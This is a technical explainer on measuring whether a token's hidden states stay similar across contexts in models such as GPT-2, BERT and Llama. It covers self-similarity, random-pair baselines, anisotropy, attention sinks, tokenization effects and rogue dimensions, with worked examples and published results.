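# Whether a token keeps the same internal representation across contexts in language models, and how to measure it

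## What a hidden state is and when two occurrences of a token can match

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns probabilities to what comes next or, in some models, to blanked-out words. It represents each piece of the text as a vector, a long list of numbers, which it revises in stages by mixing in information from the surrounding text. A model such as GPT-2 or Llama therefore has a separate vector for each place the word "bank" appears, and a new version of that vector at each stage. How closely these vectors agree mostly has to be measured, but part of the answer follows directly from how the models compute them.

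### From text to hidden states

A token is a word or piece of a word that has an entry in the model's fixed vocabulary. Most vocabularies have an entry for each word in "The bank owns the bank of the river", so the sentence becomes eight tokens, with "bank" at positions 2 and 5. An occurrence is the appearance of a token at one position in one text, so this sentence has two occurrences of "bank".

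The model stores one learned vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and starts by looking up the same embedding for both occurrences. GPT-2 then adds a second learned vector that depends only on position, so the two occurrences start out as $E_{\text{bank}} + P_2$ and $E_{\text{bank}} + P_5$ and differ by exactly $P_2 - P_5$. BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, also adds position vectors. Llama, Qwen and most other recent open models add no position vector at this stage and instead use position later, so their two starting vectors are identical.

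The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve of them in the smallest GPT-2. Each layer has two parts. Attention is the part that moves information between positions. From the current vector at each position the model computes a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ sets a score, the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and position $i$ receives the average of the values under those weights. The other part, a small network known as the MLP, works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

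$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state, the model's vector for the token at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, while $a$ and $m$ are the outputs of attention and the MLP. Lecture notes from Columbia University apply this step layer by layer to express a late hidden state as the starting vector plus everything the layers in between have added. Many papers call this running sum the residual stream, a term the Bau Lab traces to Anthropic's "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits".

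Because each hidden state is a sum, the embedding of "bank" remains a term in both hidden states at every depth. This gives a reason to expect some resemblance but doesn't guarantee it, since a layer can add a vector that cancels part of the embedding. The other terms depend on context, and each layer adds more of them. Ethayarajh (2019) found in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* that the similarity between occurrences of a word falls with depth.

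### Which words can affect "bank"

GPT-2, Llama and nearly all current chat models run left to right, which they enforce with a mask inside attention. Before the softmax, the model adds $-\infty$ to every score that links a position to a later one, so the softmax gives those links a weight of exactly zero. After layer 1, the vector at position 5 therefore depends only on the starting vectors at positions 1 to 5. After layer 2, it depends only on the layer-1 vectors at those positions, which depend only on the same five tokens, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer.

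In a left-to-right model, the context of an occurrence is the text before it, so the same token after the same preceding text has the same hidden state at each layer, whatever follows. For example, "The bank owns the bank of the river" and "The bank owns the bank across the street" are identical up to the second "bank". The first "bank" therefore has the same hidden states in both sentences, and so does the second, even though the second probably means a building when "across the street" follows. The model can still use the ending, but the evidence about which kind of bank is meant enters the hidden states of the later tokens.

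BERT has no causal mask. Its attention runs in both directions, so both occurrences of "bank" can attend to "river" from the first layer on. When the word that clarifies the meaning of "bank" comes after it, BERT's hidden state for "bank" can reflect that word, but GPT-2's cannot. If the two models are compared on the same sentences, a lower similarity between occurrences in BERT could therefore come from the extra context alone.

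### Why the same text can give slightly different vectors

When the same left-to-right model processes the same text twice, the hidden states are equal in theory, but on a real machine they may differ slightly. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines post by Horace He, gives an example in which $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. Each layer of a model adds up thousands of products for every number it produces, and the software orders these additions for speed.

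The same prompt can give different results on different runs because of batch size. A server handles several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch changes how the software splits up its sums. He showed that a common explanation, parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, is not the cause when a model is only processing text: the same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on a GPU, gave the same bits every time. He also asked a large Qwen3 model the same question 1,000 times, with the model always picking its most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses shared the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 were identical. Such routines are slower: in a separate test on a smaller model, a job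 that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same dependence on batch size in SGLang, a program for serving models.

Those differences are in output, but *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) measured changes in hidden states. In a Gemma model running in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing only the batch size moved the hidden state by a median of 0.49% of its length. Switching from 32-bit numbers to bfloat16 at a fixed batch size moved it by 0.44%. In 32-bit arithmetic on an A100 GPU, the batch-size effect disappeared for Llama and Qwen when the model processed a whole prompt at once.

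A displacement of half a percent of a vector's length makes any test of exact equality fail, but it barely changes a measure of similarity. If the displacement is at right angles to the vector, the cosine similarity between the two versions falls from 1 to about 0.99999. The noise can still change a model's answer when two options have nearly equal scores. In *Factorized Context Attention* (2026), going from one sequence at a time to batches of eight changed at most six of a Qwen3-4B model's answers to 225 multiple-choice questions, while a repeat at the same batch size reproduced every score exactly. Anyone comparing hidden states can therefore remove most of this noise by keeping the batch shape fixed.

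Hardware matters too. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, traced differences between GPU types to the same cause, since each type adds numbers in a different order. They also found that the standard chat template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the hidden instructions at the top of the conversation, so runs on either side of midnight had different preceding text. In their tests, this alone made up to 37.6% of prompts diverge, which looked just like a hardware effect.

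### Why different preceding texts give different vectors

Two occurrences of a token almost never have exactly the same final-layer hidden state if the texts before them differ. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a left-to-right model almost surely gives any two different texts different final-layer hidden states at their last token. (A function is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output.) The theorem covers every occurrence of a token because the mask makes the hidden state at position 5 of a long text equal to the last hidden state of the same text cut off after position 5. The two occurrences of "bank" in the example follow "The" and "The bank owns the", so their final-layer hidden states almost surely differ.

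"Almost surely" means with probability one over the random numbers from which training starts, and the proof needs several assumptions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum length of the text are finite.
- Each layer has at least one attention head (one set of queries, keys and values), and the vectors have at least four coordinates.
- Every component is real-analytic, meaning that around each point a convergent power series describes it. The smooth activation functions in current models qualify. The older ReLU function, which has a kink at zero, does not.
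- The starting parameters come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The argument itself is short. Fix two different texts $s$ and $s'$, write $r(s;\theta)$ for the last hidden state under parameters $\theta$, and consider the squared distance

$$g(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

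This is a real-analytic function of the parameters, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. One setting of the parameters with $g(\theta) > 0$ is enough to rule out that it is zero everywhere, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. If the texts end in different tokens, they switch the layers off and give the two tokens different embeddings. If the texts first differ earlier, they set an attention head to copy the mismatched token forward. Random starting parameters therefore have probability zero of landing on the collision set. Training cannot move them onto it either, because a gradient step cannot flatten a region of positive volume in parameter space into one of zero volume. There are only finitely many texts up to the maximum length, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

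The formal model has learned position vectors, as GPT-2 does, but many newer models handle position differently. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the analysis to each layer separately and to the Adam optimizer, but leaves out gradient clipping and low-precision training updates, both routine in large training runs. The proof also treats parameters and hidden states as exact real numbers, so it gives strong reason to expect no collisions in an actual model using 16-bit arithmetic, but does not guarantee it.

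Searches for collisions support the expectation. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two equal in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. Von Strauss also found no collisions in Llama and Qwen models, either at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few, which is unsurprising because each coordinate can then take only sixteen values.

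### Three questions in place of equality

Exact equality is therefore the wrong test, because two runs on the same text can give different vectors, and two different preceding texts practically always do. Allowing a small tolerance does not fix the test. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the distance between hidden states computed in two 16-bit formats reaches 0.92 by the last layer. That is more than the 0.620 between the closest pair of different prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that no single cutoff will separate rounding from a real change of context.

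Three questions can replace the test: whether the vectors are similar, whether the token can be identified from them, and whether their differences change the model's output.

Similarity between hidden states is a matter of degree and depends on the measure. In *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States*, plain distances between prompts grew with depth even for strings of random tokens, mainly because the vectors got longer. Differences in topic showed up only in the cosine distance after subtracting the average vector.

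Injectivity means that a token can in principle be recovered from its hidden state. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that recovers a text from its hidden states one token at a time. At each position, it appends candidate tokens to the text recovered so far and runs the model on each until the hidden state matches. It recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small's hidden states. But the algorithm needs the model and the hidden states at all earlier positions. The theorem doesn't establish whether a simple classifier can identify the token from one hidden state in contexts absent from its training data, which is a much harder test.

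Hidden states can differ greatly without changing the model's top prediction. Nikolaou and colleagues also took 10,000 passages from Wikipedia and ended each with the same words, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The predicted next word was "dog" every time, yet the hidden states of "lazy" in Llama-3.1-8B were all at least 6.2 apart at the final layer. These differences may still shift the probabilities of other words or affect later tokens, but comparing the vectors doesn't show whether they do.

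Interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, needs all three answers. Much of its work treats a direction in the space of hidden states as having a fixed meaning. A researcher trains a probe (a simple classifier, usually linear) on hidden states from one set of texts, or finds a direction that seems to represent a concept, and then applies it to texts of another kind. Probes can fail when the context changes like this. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that injectivity rules out missing information as the cause. The hidden states may have moved away from the region where the probe learned its rule, or they may hold the information in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect, and the remedy depends on which has happened. A researcher can just as easily make the opposite mistake, by finding two distant hidden states for "bank" and basing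 an account of word senses on a difference that has no effect on the model's output.

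## Collecting occurrences and computing their similarity

Computing the cosine similarity between two hidden states takes one line of code. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which occurrences count as the same token, choosing which texts to take them from, and finding a baseline for the result.

### What counts as the same token

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, often attaches a space to the word that follows it. In GPT-2, "bank" after a space and "bank" at the start of a text are therefore two vocabulary entries with separate embeddings, and "Bank" with a capital adds two more. Pooling occurrences of all four lowers the measured similarity from the embeddings onward, for reasons unrelated to context.

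Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, avoid part of this problem. Their program searches the plain text for a word and then looks up which token covers those characters, because a search for the token's own spelling would miss some variants. But the search ignores capitals, so in GPT-2 it would still pool "Bank" with "bank", which are different tokens. As a check, they look at the embedding layer, where all occurrences of the same token should be identical apart from the effect of position. Two occurrences are the same token only if their vocabulary numbers match, so comparing those numbers is a simpler check.

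A researcher who studies words also has to choose which vector to use when the tokenizer splits a word into pieces. Marques and colleagues use the hidden state at the first piece. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) uses the one at the last piece, and *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) averages over all the pieces. The choice matters most in a left-to-right model. If "revolution" is split into "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", the hidden state at "re" cannot reflect the rest of the word, but the one at "ution" can. Averaging includes every piece, but it also cancels some of the variation in each, so a four-piece word can look more stable than a one-piece word simply because more vectors were averaged.

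Whether the vectors of a word's pieces can be combined to represent the whole word depends on the model. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether adding the vectors of two pieces reproduces the arrangement of whole-word vectors. In the middle layers of Llama models, the match was close when the model had read both pieces in the same context, but almost absent when the pieces were computed separately. Reading the pieces together also improved the match in Aya and Gemma models, but the pattern across layers stayed much the same.

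The same word can also be tokenized in several ways with one vocabulary. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of "revolution", which could be a single token, the four pieces above or ten separate letters, though a tokenizer normally produces only one of these. To measure how much the split changes the vectors, they split each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in 50 alternative ways and compared the resulting vectors at every layer, scaled to length one. The vectors were closer together in models trained on randomly varied splits than in models trained only on the standard ones.

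These movements can affect answers. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama on letter puzzles split into tokens in the standard way. It scored 94%, but lost 29.8 points when they split the test questions into tokens at random. Letter puzzles are close to a worst case, because the answer depends on spelling. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, an eight-billion-parameter Llama fell only from 81.4% to 79.5%.

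Changes in spacing have a similar effect in code. *TokDrift* (2025) compares the hidden states of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after rewrites that change how code splits into tokens. The hidden states were usually very similar in the middle layers and less similar at the output layer, which suggests that the model largely compensates for the difference in tokenization. But under two of the spacing rules, similarity stayed low in the middle layers too.

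A tokenizer generally splits the same string the same way each time, so such changes are rare in ordinary prose. They occur mostly with misspellings, capitals, missing spaces and code. Restricting the sample to words that form a single token after a space avoids nearly all of them but leaves out rarer words.

### Choosing the contexts

Occurrences can come from natural text or from templates, which are fixed sentence frames into which the researcher inserts each word. Natural text has the variety of real use, but a word's topic, grammatical role and position all vary together, and they vary differently for different words. If the representation of "bank" is less stable than that of "violin", the cause may be the word itself or the wider range of texts in which people use it.

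Templates remove that ambiguity by putting every word in the same contexts at the same positions. But the result holds only for those templates, some of which will suit some words badly. For a left-to-right model, the templates also have to differ before the gap. "The ___ was old" and "The ___ was expensive" count as one context because the words after the gap can't affect the representation at the gap.

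Even in handwritten sentences, it is easy to overlook that the clue to a word's meaning comes after the word, where it can't affect a left-to-right model's representation of it. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares the two senses of words such as "bank" in three left-to-right models. One pair is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". Both "river" and "deposit money" come after "bank", so any distance between the two representations of "bank" reflects only the difference between "The" and "I need to go to the". Other pairs, such as "The dark cloud" and "The data cloud", put the clue first.

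To collect natural text, Marques and colleagues download the introductions of Wikipedia articles from chosen categories, such as "Banking" and "Rivers" for "bank". They keep only the first occurrence in each article, so that long articles don't dominate the sample, and discard it if it falls after the point where they truncate the text. This makes the occurrences more independent, but first occurrences also tend to come early, where a left-to-right model has little preceding text to use. Marques and colleagues warn that a word's position can therefore make such a model look less sensitive to context than it is. Requiring a minimum number of preceding tokens reduces the problem, as does comparing only occurrences at similar positions.

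Duplicates also need to be removed, because two occurrences of a token with the same preceding text have a cosine similarity of 1 and don't show how context affects the representation. Collecting enough occurrences is rarely difficult. For example, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) draws about 158,000 words in sentence contexts from FineWeb, a large collection of web text.

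### Setting aside the first position and long repeats

The first token of a text can attend only to itself, and in many models its hidden state becomes unlike that of any other token. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov et al., 2025) traces how this happens in Llama 2. The first attention layer gives the first token a representation that a single neuron can perfectly distinguish from those of tokens at other positions. A neuron in an early MLP then responds to this representation and adds very large values to the hidden state. Later layers give the position a disproportionate share of their attention, which is why researchers call it an attention sink. When Yona and colleagues switched off the responsible neurons, the norm of the hidden state fell sharply. They found similar mechanisms in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral.

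*OrthoRank* (Shin, Oh and Oh, 2025) measured how this affects similarity, using hidden states taken after the normalization step that precedes attention. The cosine similarity between the state at the first position and those at the next ten dropped sharply once the sink had formed, at layer 4 in Llama-2-13B and layer 2 in Mistral-7B, and then tended to rise with depth. The first position's state hardly changed after the sink formed. In Mistral, its states at all later layers had cosine similarities close to 1 with one another.

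There is also evidence that the choice of first token matters little. *APE* (2025) compares the attention keys of different tokens placed in the first position. Beyond the first layer, their cosine similarity was about 1.0 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.8 to 0.9 in a Mistral and a Gemma 2 model. Models compute keys from hidden states, so similar keys suggest, but don't prove, that the hidden states are similar too.

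An occurrence at the first position can therefore distort self-similarity in either direction. Its cosine with an occurrence from elsewhere is too low, and its cosine with another first-position occurrence is probably too high. Suppose every pair among 20 occurrences has a cosine of 0.75, and then one occurrence moves to the first position, where its cosine with all the others is 0. It is in 19 of the 190 pairs, so the average falls to 0.675. The distortion is greatest for words that often open a text, such as "The".

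The usual remedy is to drop the first position from both the self-similarity sample and the baseline. Another is to start every text with the model's beginning-of-text marker and exclude it from both. Shin and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that full stops and line breaks also act as sinks in some models. Sinks have unusually long hidden-state vectors, so plotting vector lengths will usually reveal them.

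Long runs of one repeated token cause the same problem, for a reason that a short calculation shows. Let a text consist of $k$ tokens followed by $n$ copies of a token $x$. In Llama, position affects queries and keys but not values, so in the first attention layer all $n$ copies have the same value vector $v_x$. The output at the last copy, before a fixed projection, is a weighted average:

$$a_n = (1-\varepsilon_n)\,v_x + \varepsilon_n\,\bar v_{\text{prefix}}, \qquad \varepsilon_n \le \frac{k}{n}\,e^{2B}$$

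Here $\bar v_{\text{prefix}}$ is the weighted average value of the $k$ earlier tokens, $\varepsilon_n$ is their total attention weight, and all attention scores lie between $-B$ and $B$. As $n$ grows, the weight on the earlier tokens goes to zero and $a_n$ approaches $v_x$, which is the output for a lone $x$ at the first position. The layer therefore becomes less able to distinguish the repeated token from one that starts a text. Yona and colleagues proved that this convergence holds through the whole model. The argument doesn't apply to GPT-2, because its position vectors are also part of the values.

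They also observed the effect in Llama 2 with up to 500 repetitions of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla" after a short prefix. As the repetitions increased, the first attention layer's output approached its output for the lone token, and the length of the hidden state rose toward that of the beginning-of-text marker. Runs of similar but not identical tokens can have the same effect, so a filter that looks only for exact repeats will miss some cases. Web text contains many runs of identical or similar tokens, such as rows of dashes and badly extracted tables.

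### Choosing layers and the number of occurrences

Similarity can rise and fall several times between the input and the output, so a single layer gives a poor summary. The embeddings, which count as layer 0, are a useful check on the sample, but some papers, such as *From Associations to Activations* (2026), leave them out of the results because they don't yet contain any context. The last layer also needs care because, for GPT-2 and Llama, the Hugging Face library returns a last hidden state that has already passed through the model's final normalization. This normalization rescales each coordinate separately, which changes angles and may cause a jump in similarity at the last layer.

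A sample of $n$ occurrences gives $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and each occurrence appears in a fraction $2/n$ of them. One odd sentence therefore affects 40% of the pairs when there are five occurrences, but only 4% when there are 50. Because the pairs are not independent, a confidence interval should come from resampling occurrences or documents. Marques and colleagues' program computes no interval and sets no minimum sample size.

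### The formulas and a worked example

Let $h_1^{(\ell)},\dots,h_n^{(\ell)}$ be the hidden states of token $w$ after layer $\ell$ in $n$ different contexts. Self-similarity is the average cosine over all pairs:

$$\mathrm{SelfSim}_\ell(w)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq j}\cos\!\big(h_j^{(\ell)},h_k^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The random-pair baseline is the average cosine between two occurrences $x$ and $y$ drawn at random from the whole collection, whatever their tokens:

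$$B_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\cos\!\big(h_x^{(\ell)},h_y^{(\ell)}\big)\Big]$$

The adjusted self-similarity is the difference, $\mathrm{SelfSim}_\ell(w)-B_\ell$. It measures how much more alike two occurrences of the same token are than two arbitrary occurrences.

The baseline $B_\ell$ equals $\lVert\mathbb{E}[u]\rVert^2$, where $u$ is a hidden state scaled to length one. This is because the cosine of two states is the dot product of their scaled versions, and for independent draws the average dot product equals the dot product of the averages. The baseline is therefore high exactly when the hidden states share a common direction, a condition known as anisotropy. This is also why some researchers subtract the average vector before taking cosines, as *From Associations to Activations* does, instead of subtracting a baseline afterwards.

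Suppose three occurrences of "bank" have pairwise cosines of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70. Their self-similarity is 0.75. If the baseline at that layer is 0.10, the adjusted value is 0.65, and context has changed "bank" little compared with the differences between unrelated tokens. If the baseline is 0.99, the adjusted value is −0.24, so the three occurrences are less alike than random tokens and context has changed them a great deal.

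Subtracting the baseline limits the adjusted value to at most $1-B_\ell$, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. At a baseline of 0.99, the maximum is 0.01, even for vectors that context has not changed. Adjusted self-similarity must therefore approach zero or go below it wherever the baseline approaches 1. Dividing by $1-B_\ell$ puts layers on a common scale (the first case above becomes 0.72), but it greatly magnifies small errors when the baseline is close to 1. Plotting self-similarity and the baseline as separate curves avoids both problems.

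A related measure, intra-sentence similarity, describes whether the tokens of one sentence draw together. For a sentence $s$ of $m$ tokens whose hidden states have the average $\bar h$, it is

$$\mathrm{IntraSim}_\ell(s)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos\!\big(\bar h^{(\ell)},h_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

If self-similarity is low and intra-sentence similarity is high, the model may be making representations context-specific only by moving those in the same sentence closer together. If both are low, each token's representation changes with context without becoming similar to the others in its sentence.

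The random-pair baseline is too low for this measure, however. The formula compares each token with an average that includes the token itself, so the result exceeds the typical cosine between two tokens. For $m$ vectors of equal length with an average pairwise cosine of $c$, the result equals $\sqrt{(1+(m-1)c)/m}$. Ten tokens with $c=0.30$ therefore have an intra-sentence similarity of 0.61. Subtracting a random-pair baseline of 0.30 leaves 0.31, although the ten tokens are no more alike than random ones. A fair baseline would apply the same formula to random sets of $m$ occurrences.

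### What Ethayarajh found in 2019

Ethayarajh introduced self-similarity, intra-sentence similarity and the baseline correction, and applied them to BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo. BERT and GPT-2 had twelve layers each. ELMo, an older model, had two layers of recurrent networks, which process a text word by word in each direction. His sentences came from the SemEval Semantic Textual Similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, in which the same words recur in different sentences. He kept words with at least five distinct contexts, and estimated both self-similarity and the baseline from 1,000 randomly sampled word representations.

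The baseline was well above zero almost everywhere. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply until two random words in the last layer had a cosine similarity of nearly 1. Adjusted self-similarity fell with depth in all three models, and Ethayarajh concluded that upper layers produce more context-specific representations. By his measure, GPT-2's last layer was almost maximally context-specific.

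That last result is weaker evidence than it looks. With a baseline near 1, the adjusted value would have been near zero even if context had barely affected the words' representations. Later researchers also revised his reading of the upper layers because a few coordinates with very large values can dominate the cosine.

The decline in BERT has some independent support. In *Text Rendering Strategies for Pixel Language Models*, Lotz, Salesky and colleagues (2023) used sentence pairs that share a target word, sometimes in different inflections, and compared the target word's similarity across each pair with the similarity of random words. In BERT, the gap between the two shrank steadily with depth. In a model that reads text as small images of letter pairs, the gap grew until the final layers, so transformers do not necessarily show this decline.

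Averaged over 500 sentences, intra-sentence similarity rose with depth in ELMo. It fell with depth in BERT but stayed above the baseline, and in GPT-2 it was about equal to the baseline. Ethayarajh concluded from these results that words in the same sentence resemble each other more than random words do in BERT, but not in GPT-2.

The mismatch in the baseline undermines both halves of that conclusion. The excess in ELMo and BERT was above 0.20 in all but one layer, but ten unrelated tokens would produce an excess of 0.20 to 0.34 at any baseline up to 0.6. BERT's values could therefore arise even if words in the same sentence were no more alike than other words. GPT-2 is harder to explain, because the same arithmetic predicts an excess of 0.20 at its baseline of 0.6, and Ethayarajh found almost none. The formula assumes vectors of equal length, and he did not describe removing the first position.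 If GPT-2's hidden state at that position is very long, as Llama's is, the sentence average would point mostly in its direction and away from the other words. The rise in ELMo's excess is the most reliable of the three findings, because its baseline also rose with depth, which would normally shrink the spurious excess.

### Measurements in decoder models of 2025 and 2026

Scott and colleagues come closest to repeating the self-similarity measurement in newer left-to-right models (decoders). For each model, they took 156 to 167 homonyms (words with two unrelated meanings) and computed the cosine distance between each word's hidden states in two sentences. The table shows these distances converted to similarities. The GPT-2 figures are means and the others are medians. The last row is a control in which a word such as "cat" keeps its meaning and only the order of the sentence changes.

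| Word pairs | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, homonyms | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, homonyms | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, homonyms | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, reordered sentences | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

In all three models, occurrences of a word are least similar in the middle layers and then become more similar again. This differs from the steady decline in similarity reported in 2019. Words with related meanings, such as "mouse" (the animal and the device), showed the same pattern. In *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025) used an angular measure corrected for anisotropy. According to Scott and colleagues, this study also found that the separation between senses in Llama and Qwen models rises and then falls in the late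 layers.

Scott and colleagues interpret the middle-layer dip as a separation of meanings, but the control only partly supports this. Homonyms differed much more than reordered words at every layer. However, the reordered sentences contain the same words, while the homonym sentences share little besides the target. No condition uses the same word with the same meaning in two unrelated sentences. The control also dips in the middle layers and partly recovers, so at least some of the pattern appears even when the word's meaning does not change. Scott and colleagues also kept only pairs for which the model's next-word predictions clearly differed, and they set the boundaries between early, middle and late layers after looking at initial results.

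Ait Hou and Hwa's design includes the missing condition. They used 407 words with several meanings from SemCor, a collection of sentences in which people have labelled the sense of each word. They compared four kinds of pairs: same word and same meaning, same word and different meaning, different words with the same meaning, and unrelated words. In nine models of up to 70 billion parameters, similarity followed that order. Two occurrences of "bank" with different meanings were more alike than two synonyms, which suggests that the identity of the word counts for more than its meaning. To express the advantage, they divided it by the full range:

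$$R_{\text{lex}}=\frac{\text{same word, different meaning}-\text{different word, same meaning}}{\text{same word, same meaning}-\text{unrelated words}}$$

In GPT-2, this ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth but stayed above zero at every layer. Averaged over the layers of Llama-2-70B, it was 0.45, based on similarities of 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. These cosines compare activations inside the MLP, not hidden states, so the values cannot be compared with those of Scott and colleagues. The ordering still shows that a shared word affects activations throughout the network even when its meaning changes.

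The random-pair baseline varies far more across recent models than the 2019 results suggest. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports baselines above 0.85 at mid-depth in every model it covers from the BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3, SmolLM3 and XGLM families. Some layers in OPT and Qwen3 reached 0.99 or more. In four of the five families, the baseline rose quickly, stayed high through the middle layers and dropped sharply in the last two. GPT-2's baseline instead climbed to its maximum at the end. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares the last tokens of different prompts and reports values of about 0.2 for Llama and Mistral and 0.8 for Pythia, with little change from layer to layer. Feng and colleagues also found that the baseline rose in all layers when they retrained Llama models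 to attend in both directions, so training can shift it within one family.

Scott and colleagues did not measure a baseline similarity between unrelated tokens, and taking one from a related model would be risky. Two occurrences of a homonym had a median cosine of 0.37 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-32B, while the baseline from Qwen3 is 0.99. Together, these figures would make the two occurrences far less alike than unrelated tokens, which is hard to believe because both start from the same embedding. More probably, the two Qwen generations differ, or the two studies sampled or processed their hidden states differently. Until someone measures self-similarity and the baseline on the same occurrences in these models, the rise in similarity after the middle layers could be specific to occurrences of the same word or shared by all hidden states.

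## Correcting for a few dimensions that dominate the similarity

A random-pair baseline close to 1 looks like a property of whole vectors, but a single coordinate can produce it. Suppose every hidden state at some layer has the value 10 in one coordinate, and the rest of the vector (the remainder) has length 3. If two unrelated tokens have perpendicular remainders, their cosine is

$$\frac{10^2+0}{10^2+3^2}=\frac{100}{109}=0.917$$

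Suppose two occurrences of "bank" have a cosine of 0.8 when the dominant coordinate is left out. With it included, their cosine is $(100+0.8\times 9)/109=0.983$, only 0.066 above the baseline for unrelated tokens, which looks like almost no stability. Without that coordinate, the unrelated tokens have a cosine of 0, so the gap is 0.8.

Dividing the difference by $1-B_\ell$ recovers the 0.8 in this case, since $0.066/0.083 \approx 0.8$. He, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, used this rescaling to compare phrases such as "eager beaver" with their synonyms. But it works here only because the large coordinate is the same in every vector. If that coordinate were instead +10 in half of all occurrences and −10 in the other half, regardless of the token, unrelated pairs would have cosines of 0.917 or −0.917, and the baseline would be 0. Two occurrences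 of "bank" would score 0.983 when the signs match and −0.851 when they don't, which again averages 0.066. With a baseline of 0, the rescaling would leave that average at 0.066 instead of recovering 0.8. He and colleagues note that their measure does not directly address such coordinates.

A coordinate with a large mean can distort the cosine by raising the baseline. A coordinate with a large variance can distort it even if the baseline stays at zero. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) named these coordinates rogue dimensions and showed that they account for much of what earlier researchers had attributed to context.

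### How much one coordinate contributes

The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Averaging the $i$-th term over random pairs gives the contribution of coordinate $i$ to the baseline. If all 768 coordinates of GPT-2 contributed equally, each would supply 0.13% of it. Timkey and van Schijndel computed the contributions in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained BERT) and XLNet (which learns to predict words in shuffled orders). They drew 500,000 pairs from 85,000 tokens of random Wikipedia articles, in sequences of 128 tokens.

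They also tested whether a few coordinates determine which pairs look similar. They deleted the coordinates that contributed most to the cosine, recomputed the cosine of every pair, and correlated the new values with the old ones. The squared correlation, $r^2$, is the share of the variation in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates can explain.

| Model and layer | Baseline | Share from the largest coordinate | $r^2$ without one coordinate | $r^2$ without three |
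|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 0.763 | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 0.884 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 0.663 | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 0.996 | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 0.031 | 0.998 | 0.993 |

In layer 11 of XLNet, one coordinate accounted for more than 99% of the expected similarity between two random tokens. In the next layer, the leading coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Word2Vec, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector, had no such coordinate.

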